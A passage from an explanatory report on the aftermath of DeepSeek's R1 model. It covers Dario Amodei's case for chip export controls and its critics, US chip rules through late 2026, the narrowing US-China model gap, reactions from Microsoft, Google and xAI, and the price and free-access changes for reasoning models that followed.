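CSIS also explained how the H800 had stayed legal. The October 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia reduced just the connection speed, far sooner than US officials had thought possible. Officials realised by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but the Commerce Department took until October 2023 to close the gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Chinese companies bought enormous numbers of the chips in the meantime. Amodei took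 DeepSeek's mixed fleet as a sign that the controls were "working and adapting", since the lab would otherwise have had only H100s. But DeepSeek had also achieved a lot with chips it had been able to buy legally.

### The argument for controls

Amodei's case for export controls has five steps:

1. Labs put savings from efficiency into better models, so the best models will keep costing more to train.
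2. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. Several US companies will have that many chips by then. China will not be able to make competitive ones itself, so it would have to get them from abroad.
4. Controls cannot keep tens of thousands of chips out of China, but well-enforced controls can keep out millions.
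5. Controls will therefore decide whether both countries have such AI, in a "bipolar" world, or only the United States and its allies, in a "unipolar" one.

Amodei feared that in a bipolar world China would devote more of its talent and money to military uses of AI and could take "a commanding lead on the global stage". In a unipolar world, he thought the United States might make a temporary lead last by using its AI to build better AI. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but was concerned about the government they answered to.

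Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He valued 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips cost $20 billion and five million cost $100 billion.

### Scarcity and efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, drew the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up. According to Brookings, American engineers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to find better methods. Once China could also make advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods.

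Lin and Heim gave three replies. First, American labs also work hard on efficiency, so a lab doesn't need a compute shortage to have that incentive. Second, a shortage limits how many experiments a lab can run, and if having less compute really led to better ideas, poorly funded start-ups would lead the field. Third, controls take time to work, and DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the controls began and its H800s while the first version still allowed their sale.

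V3 partly supports Brookings, because DeepSeek designed it around the H800's slow links. Amodei went too far if he meant that the controls had hardly influenced DeepSeek's engineering. But the controls helped China overall only if these improvements outweighed what the lab could have done with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently did not think they did. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* quoted him as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was bans on chip shipments.

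Brookings also raised two practical objections that held up better over time. It said that a black market already supplied restricted chips, and that Chinese companies could use chips in other countries without owning them. Both objections undermine the fourth step in Amodei's argument.

### Whether controls could keep out millions of chips

The controls of January 2025 were not strict enough for Amodei's purposes. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had legally made over a million H20s specifically for China in nine months. By Lin and Heim's ratio, a million H20s have the processing power of about 150,000 H100s, though they are more useful for running reasoning models than that figure implies.

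Amodei wanted the US government to ban the H20 as well. Soon after the essay, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that the chip was unsuitable for pretraining but good for generating text. Reasoning models generate a lot of text, both in use and during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek might have used H20s for that part of R1's training. His fourth step therefore depended on the government tightening the controls.

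The third step depended on Chinese chipmakers staying behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that they would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because the critical period would be 2026, 2027 or "at the latest, 2030". Rhodium Group was less sure that the controls would hold them back even that long. It cited a report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its AI production line from 20% to 40% in a year, which doubles output per wafer. Lin and Heim replied that Huawei's chips were improving much more slowly than its competitors' and that shortages of chipmaking equipment would widen the gap.

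### Diffusion, theft and self-interest

Amodei's essay attracted wide attention in China. One AI engineer wrote a long reply, which Geopolitechs printed in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer agreed with Amodei that V3 and R1 were a predictable step that any well-funded, capable team could have taken, but drew the opposite conclusion about export controls. The engineer argued that controls might change the pace of progress but could not keep any large country out, because researchers everywhere build on the same papers and code. R1-Zero was the engineer's best example, because a lab could have reached its level without OpenAI's data.

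The engineer accepted that export controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, and Amodei accepted that China would eventually catch up. They disagreed mainly about how much the delay mattered. Amodei thought a year or two could be decisive because AI would soon help build its successors. The case for controls is much weaker without that belief, which Amodei presents only as a possibility in his essay.

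Theft is a more direct threat to the unipolar world, since a spy who steals a model's weights gets the result of all that training at once. The essay does not discuss theft, but ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised it with Amodei. Amodei said that protecting the best models from a determined state for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the US government and from the models themselves. He noted that a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would struggle more to develop the next one. Chips would still matter after a theft, because a country with few of them could run only a limited number of copies. Even so, controls alone cannot secure the lead Amodei wanted. He thought two years was the longest lead possible, and he hoped to use part of it to make AI safer.

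Some critics suspected his motives. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented his argument as a choice between American and Chinese ownership of all-powerful AI. Geopolitechs reported that some Chinese AI specialists felt the essay was "a bit small-minded", and quoted one telling Amodei, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter."

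Anthropic stood to gain from export controls, because a DeepSeek with fewer chips would be a weaker competitor. That is a good reason to distrust figures only Anthropic could supply, particularly Sonnet's cost and how far V3 trailed it, but a weaker reason to dismiss Amodei's case for the controls, which he had made before R1 came out and which researchers at RAND and CSIS largely shared.

### The chip rules from 2025 to 2026

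The US government did not follow Amodei's advice for long. It loosened the controls on balance until November 2026.

- January 2025: In its last days, the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Framework. According to Rhodium Group, it would give 18 close partners free access to advanced chips, limit supplies to most other countries and continue to bar China.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 to China, then agrees to allow them again. In May, it says it will not enforce certain requirements of the Diffusion Framework, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* recounts.
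- November 2025: The Commerce Department suspends a rule that had extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, to approved customers in China.
- 13 January 2026: The Commerce Department stops rejecting most applications to export the H200 and begins to judge them case by case. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions.
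- 14 January 2026: Trump imposes a 25% tariff, described by Mayer Brown (2026), which applies to eligible chips that pass through the United States on the way to China.
- August 2026: Nvidia has shipped its first H200s to China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries.

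The H200 decision reversed the policy Amodei had defended. It had always been illegal to sell the H100 to China, but Chinese companies could now apply to buy a better chip. The rule requires independent testing of the chips and checks on who uses them. It also caps shipments of each product to China at half the number American customers have received. This cap allows far more chips than the tens of thousands Amodei was prepared to tolerate. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could have sent up to 500,000 to China.

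Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese labs, because Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

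The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 chips at Amodei's rough price of $20,000 each. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or Reuters' sources may have been wrong. But both figures suggest that China could have imported many more H200s than it did. Amodei had written that well-enforced US controls were "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". But by late 2026, the Chinese government was holding back at least as many H200s as the US government was.

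The new rule in November dealt with remote access, the weakness Brookings had pointed out in January 2025. Overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspected it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that he worried less about rented chips than exported ones, because the United States could cut off access at once, but that large-scale renting would eventually have to stop.

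### The gap between US and Chinese models

Amodei had expected the period in which several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly. Instead, China's best models have moved closer to America's. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. In the same period, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were matching DeepSeek's progress.

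A gap in test scores does not translate directly into a lag in time. When the best models approach full marks on a test, even a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. The comparison also leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released. Still, Amodei's account of reasoning models implied that the gap would widen, and Chinese companies narrowed it without the millions of advanced chips that he thought they would soon need to keep up.

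Defenders of the controls can point out that Chinese labs had legal access to weaker chips for much of the period and could rent better ones abroad, and that the US government accused them of distilling American models on a large scale. The gap might also have closed sooner without the controls. But Lin and Heim's argument that controls need time is harder to accept in late 2026, three years after the ban on the H800, than it was in February 2025.

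Amodei's view of Chinese chips was better supported. AsiaOne reported that Beijing was turning away H200s even as Chinese companies' demand for computing power grew. Those companies probably would not have wanted American chips if Huawei could have supplied enough good ones. Bloomberg Intelligence also attributed the American labs' remaining lead partly to their plentiful supply of Nvidia chips. Chips therefore still gave the American labs an advantage, though a smaller one than Amodei had predicted.

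Amodei forecast that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and as of December 2026 that period had a year left. If such AI requires millions of chips, the controls could still matter as much as he claimed, but the United States would first have to enforce them more consistently than it did in the two years after his essay.

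## Google, Microsoft and xAI: praise, doubt and quick adoption

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised R1 at the World Economic Forum in Davos in the week of its release, several days before share prices fell. He told CNBC that the model was "super impressive". According to Windows Central, his reasons were that R1 was an open-source model that reasoned before answering and that it used compute very efficiently.

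Early on Monday 27 January, hours before Nvidia's record loss, Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on X. He predicted that as AI became more efficient and accessible, its use would "skyrocket, turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of". Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) treated the post as a serious economic remark about DeepSeek and the future of AI. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) called it a "happy spin" on the news. The post was probably both, since Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and needed the prediction to be right.

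### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper steam power was worth using in many more places. Nadella expected more efficient AI to increase demand for chips in the same way.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day using 1,000 chip-hours. A new method then cuts the chip time per answer to a tenth, and the company cuts its price to match.

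| Situation | Questions a day | Chip-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 million | 1,000 |
| New method, use grows 5 times | 5 million | 500 |
| New method, use grows 10 times | 10 million | 1,000 |
| New method, use grows 20 times | 20 million | 2,000 |

Total chip use rises only if demand grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price drops by 1%. If *ε* stays constant and both the chip time per answer and the price fall by a factor of *k*, total chip use changes by a factor of

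$$\frac{k^{\varepsilon}}{k} = k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

This is greater than 1 only when *ε* is greater than 1. In the table, fivefold growth corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7 and twentyfold growth to about 1.3. The paradox also requires companies to pass their savings on, because customers respond only to the prices they pay.

Nadella gave no estimate of the elasticity, but Microsoft's results offer his argument some support. On its earnings call of 29 January, Microsoft (2025) reported that revenue from Azure's AI services had grown 157% in a year and that demand still exceeded its capacity. Nadella said that software improvements typically cut the cost of running each generation of models more than tenfold for the same performance. If Microsoft's prices were falling at anything like that rate, customers' use must have grown faster than prices fell for revenue to rise. But the models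 were also improving, and many customers were trying AI for the first time, so lower prices may explain only part of the growth.

### R1 on Azure

Microsoft made R1 available on the day of that call, nine days after the model's release. Developers could run it through Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue of more than 1,800 models on Microsoft's cloud, or try it on GitHub, the company's site for programmers. According to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*, which relied on unnamed sources, Nadella and his senior team had pushed engineers to test and deploy R1, and the turnaround was unusually quick for a company of its size.

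Nadella later described the effort to Bloomberg Businessweek. According to an extract on OODA Loop, he gathered his deputies from Davos, and they set up a virtual war room on Microsoft Teams. He said that nobody had come close to OpenAI before, and that R1 "was the first model I've seen post some points". Windows Central's *Microsoft's allegiance isn't to OpenAI's pricey models*, which summarised more of the interview, reported that over 100 employees studied DeepSeek's paper and checked the model's security. "People didn't sleep," said Asha Sharma, who led Microsoft's AI platform. After about 48 hours the paper seemed to hold up, and Nadella's instruction was "Get it out".

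Microsoft's war room is much better documented than Meta's because the people who ran it spoke on the record. Its engineers had to decide whether R1 was fit to sell, while Meta's reportedly wanted to learn how to build something like it.

In two days, Microsoft could have run the downloaded model, repeated some of its tests and tried to provoke harmful answers. It did not have time to repeat the training, so it could not have confirmed the $5.6 million figure or ruled out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available* said the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but gave no results. Microsoft applied its own content filter by default and let customers switch it off.

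### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was reportedly helping it investigate whether DeepSeek had taken data through OpenAI's API, but it was now offering DeepSeek's model to its own customers. Nadella had seemed resigned to such copying even before R1. On the BG2 podcast on 12 December, he said it was "impossible to control distillation" and joked that the practice was "kind of like piracy".

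R1 could both cost Microsoft money and earn it some. OpenAI's API ran exclusively on Azure, and the two companies shared revenue. OpenAI's new commitments to Azure had also driven a 67% rise in Microsoft's commercial bookings that quarter. At DeepSeek's own price, a customer who switched from o1 to R1 would have to use 27 times as many output tokens to spend the same amount. But DeepSeek's licence let Microsoft sell R1 without paying DeepSeek, and customers who ran it on Azure would often buy storage and other services too.

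Microsoft had already begun to loosen its ties with OpenAI. In the week of R1's release, the companies announced that OpenAI could rent computing power from others if it gave Microsoft the first chance to supply it. The Verge linked the change to Nadella's doubts about spending heavily on the best models when cheaper ones would soon follow. R1 is unlikely to have caused the new deal, because Nadella had voiced those doubts in December and the companies must have been negotiating for some time.

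On the earnings call, Nadella said that DeepSeek had made "some real innovations" and that OpenAI had found some of the same things in o1. He said these innovations would now become commodities and customers would benefit most. He considered this "all good news" for a "hyperscaler", a company that rents out computing on a vast scale.

Nadella was more demanding with his own staff. At an employee-only meeting in early 2025, he said DeepSeek had set a new bar for Microsoft's AI work, according to TechMentors' *Satya Nadella*, a repost of a report by The Verge. Microsoft stayed interested in DeepSeek even after OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of copying their models. Business Chief's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* reported that the company had considered hosting a version of DeepSeek as it expanded its range of cheaper models.

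### Pichai and Hassabis

On 4 February, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, what the news from China meant for the long-term cost of AI. In the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, Pichai called DeepSeek "a tremendous team" that had done "very, very good work". He then said that two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning version, Flash Thinking, were among the most efficient available, "including comparing to DeepSeek's V3 and R1".

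Pichai also made Nadella's argument without mentioning Jevons. He expected AI to keep getting cheaper to use, which would make more uses worthwhile, and gave this as a reason for Google's investment. Alphabet planned to spend $75 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Like Microsoft, it had more demand from cloud customers than it could serve.

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab, DeepMind, at the time, was less generous. In Paris on 9 February, just before a government summit on AI, he called DeepSeek's model "probably the best work" to have come out of China but said it contained "no actual new scientific advance", according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. He added that Google and DeepMind had invented many of the techniques it used. He also mentioned AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself,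 according to TMTPost's *DeepMind CEO Praises DeepSeek but Calls Hype Overblown* (2025).

The comparison with AlphaZero is fair up to a point. Both systems learned from rewards, AlphaZero without human games and R1-Zero without human solutions to reasoning problems. But AlphaZero also searched through possible moves. DeepSeek's paper reports that the team tried a similar search for language but could not make it work well at scale, and R1-Zero did not use one. DeepSeek had also developed its own way of scoring answers and a compressed form of memory for its models. Hassabis was right that R1 belonged to an existing line of research, but "no actual new scientific advance" understates what DeepSeek contributed.

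The next day Hassabis told Bloomberg that the $5.6 million figure was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final round of training. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, also quoted him as saying that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". Amodei had used a calculation to reach much the same view, but Hassabis gave no numbers. His complaint about the figure fits the press coverage better than it fits DeepSeek, whose V3 report had stated what the total left out. He also said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled Western models, but gave no details.

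Hassabis said nearly the same thing privately to Google's staff at a company-wide meeting on 12 February. Pichai read out a question, compiled by AI from employees' submissions, about what Google could learn from DeepSeek. CNBC obtained the audio, and NBC Philadelphia carried its report as *Google AI chief tells employees company has ‘all the ingredients'*. Hassabis repeated his doubts about the cost and said that DeepSeek had probably used more hardware than it admitted. He said that Google had "more efficient, more performant models" and that he was "very calm and confident". He also called DeepSeek's team the best he had seen come out of China and "something to be taken seriously".

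The recording makes it less likely that his public confidence was only for investors. It is weaker evidence of how Google's engineers felt, since a chief executive addressing the whole company is trying to reassure people and knows his words may leak.

### Was Gemini as efficient?

A Barclays analyst asked Pichai how much it cost Google to generate a million tokens on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Pichai gave no figure but said that the advantage was "effectively captured" in Google's prices, so the list prices of February 2025 are a reasonable test of that advantage. The last column shows the cost of a job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens, without discounts for repeated input.

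| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3, introductory price until 8 February | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3, from 8 February | $0.27 | $1.10 | $1.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $3.84 |

Pichai's claim holds up well against V3. Flash and V3 cost the same for this job in the week of the call, and Flash was much cheaper once DeepSeek's introductory price ended. The comparison with R1 is harder because Flash didn't reason at length before answering. Flash Thinking did, but Google was still offering it as a free experiment, so it had no price to compare with R1's.

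A low price also doesn't prove a low cost, since Google earns most of its money from advertising and could afford to sell tokens at a loss to win developers. Hassabis went further than Pichai and told Bloomberg that Gemini was also more efficient in training, adding, "We just don't talk about it very much." Google had not published what Gemini cost to train, so outsiders couldn't check his claim.

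### Musk and Grok 3

Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, first reacted on 27 January by replying only "Obviously" to a clip of Alexandr Wang's claim that DeepSeek had hidden chips. Musk was more complimentary at the German newspaper WELT's business summit at the end of the month, where he said he expected the team to do "many great things" but denied that R1 was "some complete revolution in AI". TechNode (2025) also quoted his prediction that "xAI and others will soon be releasing models that are better than DeepSeek".

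On 13 February, Musk told a summit in Dubai that xAI's next model, Grok 3, outperformed everything yet released and was at times "scary smart", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). xAI presented the model the following Monday. Bangkok Post's *Musk unveils 'smartest AI on Earth'* reported that Grok 3 beat V3, GPT-4o and models from Google and Anthropic on xAI's own benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. xAI also showed a reasoning version, which is more directly comparable to R1, and ranked it above R1.

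Musk kept his promise within about three weeks, at least by xAI's own tests. He also said that Grok 3 had finished pretraining in early January, before R1 came out. xAI trained Grok 3 with more than ten times the computing power used for its predecessor. The model's success supports OpenAI's argument that extra chips still improve models, but it doesn't show that xAI could match DeepSeek's efficiency.

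### Commercial position

The companies' different businesses explain much of the difference in tone. A company that rents out computing can profit from any popular model, while one that sells access to its own model may lose customers to a free one. Nadella, who had a cloud business to grow, welcomed R1 and offered it to customers. Musk was about to launch a rival model and played R1 down. Google had both kinds of business, and Pichai and Hassabis mixed praise with claims that Gemini was better. Investors made a similar distinction on 27 January. McKenna (2025), in *Why DeepSeek is great news for Microsoft and software stocks*, observed that chipmakers' shares plunged while most of the other technology giants and big software companies were unscathed.

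The explanation is weaker for Microsoft than Nadella suggested. Its shares fell after the earnings call, mainly because of concerns about cloud growth and costs. Fortune (2025) reported that some investors also wondered whether relying on OpenAI had been shortsighted and whether efficient models would make Microsoft's data centres hard to justify. A cloud company gains from cheaper models only if the Jevons condition holds. With an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold gain in efficiency would leave half of Microsoft's AI chips idle. Open weights also let every other cloud company offer R1, which limits what any of them can charge for it.

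Commercial position also doesn't explain the reactions at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had the most to lose from a free rival to o1, yet Mark Chen credited DeepSeek with independently finding some of o1's core ideas, which was more generous than anything Hassabis said about DeepSeek's science. Meta gave Llama away and so had little model revenue to protect, but the reports of alarm there were the most dramatic. Its engineers had staked their reputation on building the best open model. Professional pride probably influenced Hassabis too, since Google's sales hardly depended on who had invented the techniques in R1.

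## Prices and free access after R1

When DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, anyone could use it free in DeepSeek's chatbot, while ChatGPT's free users had no reasoning model. A month later, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all offering a reasoning model free, and OpenAI was selling developers one for a fraction of o1's price. Some of these changes were already under way when R1 came out, and at the time OpenAI publicly credited R1 with only one of them.

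| Date in 2025 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | OpenAI | Altman promises o3-mini to free ChatGPT users |
| 24 January | Microsoft | Some free users of the Copilot chatbot find Think Deeper, its reasoning feature, with a limit of three messages a day |
| 29 January | Microsoft | Think Deeper, which runs on o1, becomes free for all Copilot users |
| 31 January | OpenAI | Free users get o3-mini, and the daily limit for Plus and Team subscribers rises from 50 messages with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini |
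| 5 February | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking becomes free in the Gemini app |
| 6 February | OpenAI | ChatGPT shows a fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning |
| 12 February | OpenAI | Altman promises free users unlimited access to GPT-5 |
| 20 February | xAI | Grok 3 becomes free "for a short time" |
| 25 February | Microsoft | Free users get unlimited use of Think Deeper and Copilot's voice feature |
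| 13 March | Google | Everyone can use Gemini's Deep Research free a few times a month |
| 19 March | Microsoft | Think Deeper moves from o1 to o3-mini |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 starts to reach free users |

The companies or their leaders announced all of these changes themselves, except for the Copilot trial of 24 January, which users noticed.

### What free users got

Microsoft had offered Copilot's Think Deeper feature since October 2024, as an experiment for paying users in some countries. On 29 January, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote on X that everyone could now use o1 in Copilot "everywhere at no cost" (reproduced in Thurrott, 2025). Microsoft was giving away a model that its partner OpenAI offered only to paying subscribers in ChatGPT.

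Free users still had a limit for another four weeks. Microsoft removed it on 25 February, but warned of delays at busy times and kept preferred access for paying customers (*Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice*, 2025). According to Microsoft's *Copilot Release Notes* (2025), Think Deeper moved from o1 to o3-mini, at its high setting, in the week of 19 March.

That was an improvement only for some questions. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini at its high setting solved 83.6% of the AIME problems, more than o1, but OpenAI still recommended o1 for general knowledge. Microsoft had suggested using Think Deeper to choose an electric car or plan a home renovation. General knowledge probably matters more for those tasks than competition mathematics, so some answers may have got worse.

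OpenAI let free users try o3-mini by pressing a "Reason" button or asking ChatGPT to redo an answer, but Axios noted that it was unclear how many messages they could send. Plus and Team subscribers got a definite message limit, and o3-mini was a better model than the o1-mini it replaced. People on the $200 plan could use o3-mini without limit.

In *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*, Google offered Flash Thinking "at no cost" and noted that the model showed its thought process. MacRumors' *Google Launches New Versions of Gemini, Including 'Thinking' Model* (2025) reported the announcement the same day, 5 February. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the model was available to the app's paying users, which contradicts Google's post. 9to5Google (2025) confirmed Google's account in March, reporting that all free users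 had the model.

Google then opened up Deep Research, a tool it had launched in December that writes reports from web searches. Google's *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* announced that everyone could try it "a few times a month". OpenAI had started charging for a very similar tool in February, so Google may well have been responding more to OpenAI than to DeepSeek.

xAI made the least commitment. It opened Grok 3 to everyone a few days after presenting it, including a "Think" mode for reasoning. Engadget's *xAI's Grok 3 is available for free to everyone* (2025) quoted Musk's post that this was only "for a short time". xAI's own post said "until our servers melt", according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI says ‘world’s smartest’ Grok 3 available for free*. Subscribers, who paid $30 or $40 a month, got more use of the model. A short free trial is an ordinary way for a newcomer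 to find customers, and xAI had far fewer than OpenAI or Google.

Altman made the most generous promise, writing in February that ChatGPT's free tier would have unlimited access to GPT-5. Subscribers would get versions that ran "at higher intelligence levels", in Fortune's words (2025). GPT-5 would also merge OpenAI's ordinary and reasoning models into one system that automatically adjusted how long it reasoned. It began to reach free users on 7 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. However, OpenAI did not lift the limit on free users' messages until a year later.

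Few people used the free reasoning that OpenAI added in January. Altman disclosed in August that fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, and that 7% did after its launch. Among Plus subscribers, the share rose from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), who reposted the figures, took them as a sign of how few people had ever changed ChatGPT's default model. The "Reason" button therefore affected most people's daily use less than its news coverage suggested. GPT-5 made a bigger difference because people no longer had to ask for reasoning.

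### Launch prices for developers

Developers pay separately for the text they send to a model (input) and the text it generates (output). The table shows the combined price of a million tokens of each. R1's prices come from DeepSeek's launch announcement and o1's from OpenAI's *o1* page. *Reasoning in High Gear*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives the launch price of o3-mini and the old price of o1-mini.

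| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One million of each | Multiple of R1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $75.00 | 27.4 |
| o1-mini, price before o3-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 | $15.00 | 5.5 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $5.50 | 2.0 |
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $2.74 | 1.0 |

OpenAI cut DeepSeek's price advantage from about 27 times to two by releasing a new model, o3-mini, and left o1's price unchanged. Developers could save 93% by switching from o1 to o3-mini for mathematics, coding and science, where the two models performed about equally well. They still had to pay o1's price for general knowledge or for questions about images, which o3-mini could not handle.

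McKay, in *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*, calculated that o3-mini was also 63% cheaper than o1-mini. OpenAI's *o1-mini* page now lists both models at the same price of $1.10 and $4.40, so OpenAI must have lowered the older model's price to match the new one.

McKay also wrote that o3-mini matched or beat DeepSeek's prices after allowing for caching and hosting. Developers get a caching discount on input they have sent before, such as a long document that comes with every question. OpenAI charged $0.55 per million cached tokens and DeepSeek $0.14. Even if all the input in the example were cached, o3-mini would still cost slightly more than twice as much as R1, at $4.95 compared with $2.33.

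Tangermann's *OpenAI Seems to Be Low Key Panicking* pointed out that DeepSeek had to limit access to its models because it was short of servers. Some developers could not buy R1 from DeepSeek at its low price, so OpenAI faced weaker competition than DeepSeek's listed prices suggest.

OpenAI had finished o3-mini before R1 came out, but it could still have changed the price in the eleven days between R1's release and o3-mini's launch. It did not say that it had. In the launch announcement, OpenAI presented the model as part of a 95% fall in its per-token prices since GPT-4 and did not mention DeepSeek.

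### Why the price per token can mislead

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it starts its answer, and developers pay for all of them, even when the company hides them. The cost of one answer in dollars is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{reasoning}} + n_{\text{answer}})}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here *p* is a price per million tokens and *n* is a number of tokens. A price list gives only the two prices. Suppose a developer sends a 1,000-token question to each of three models and gets a 500-token answer from each. The amounts of reasoning below are invented.

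| Model | Reasoning tokens | Total output tokens | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 25.5 cents |
| o3-mini | 3,500 | 4,000 | 1.9 cents |
| R1 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 2.2 cents |

In this example, R1's answer costs more than o3-mini's, although its tokens cost half as much. R1 becomes more expensive than o3-mini once it writes a little more than twice as many tokens. R1 would need to write about 116,000 tokens, 29 times as many as o1 wrote, for its answer to cost as much as o1's. R1's price advantage over o1 therefore holds even if it writes far more, but a developer choosing between R1 and o3-mini had to run both on typical questions and compare the costs.

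The same problem arises with o3-mini's effort settings. Developers paid the same price per token at low, medium and high effort, but answers cost more at high effort because the model used more reasoning tokens. OpenAI's highest scores for o3-mini came from the high setting, so comparing those scores with the price per token makes the model look like a better bargain than it was.

Accuracy also affects which model is cheaper. If a developer can check each answer and retry after a wrong one, the average cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If o3-mini, at 1.9 cents per attempt, were right 60% of the time and R1, at 2.2 cents, were right 80% of the time, a correct answer would cost about 3.2 cents from o3-mini and 2.8 cents from R1, making R1 cheaper again. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens can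 represent different amounts of text in different models.

### OpenAI shows more of its reasoning

Before R1, OpenAI showed users only a short summary of its models' chain of thought. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained that these summaries made it hard for developers to follow a model's logic and adjust their prompts. The summaries were also sometimes wrong.

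R1 showed users all of its reasoning. In OpenAI's Reddit session on 31 January, a user asked whether the company would let people see all of its models' thinking tokens. Altman answered that it would soon show "a much more helpful and detailed version of this", and added, "credit to r1 for updating us." The headset brand VIVE printed the exchange in a blog post. By "updating", Altman presumably meant that R1 had changed OpenAI's mind. This was the only change to free access, prices or visible reasoning that winter that a company linked to R1 when announcing it.

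OpenAI kept the promise six days later but still did not show the raw reasoning. According to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025), a TechCrunch report, the model first thinks freely. It then reviews its raw chain of thought, removes anything unsafe, simplifies complicated ideas and writes a longer summary than before. OpenAI said it had "found a balance".

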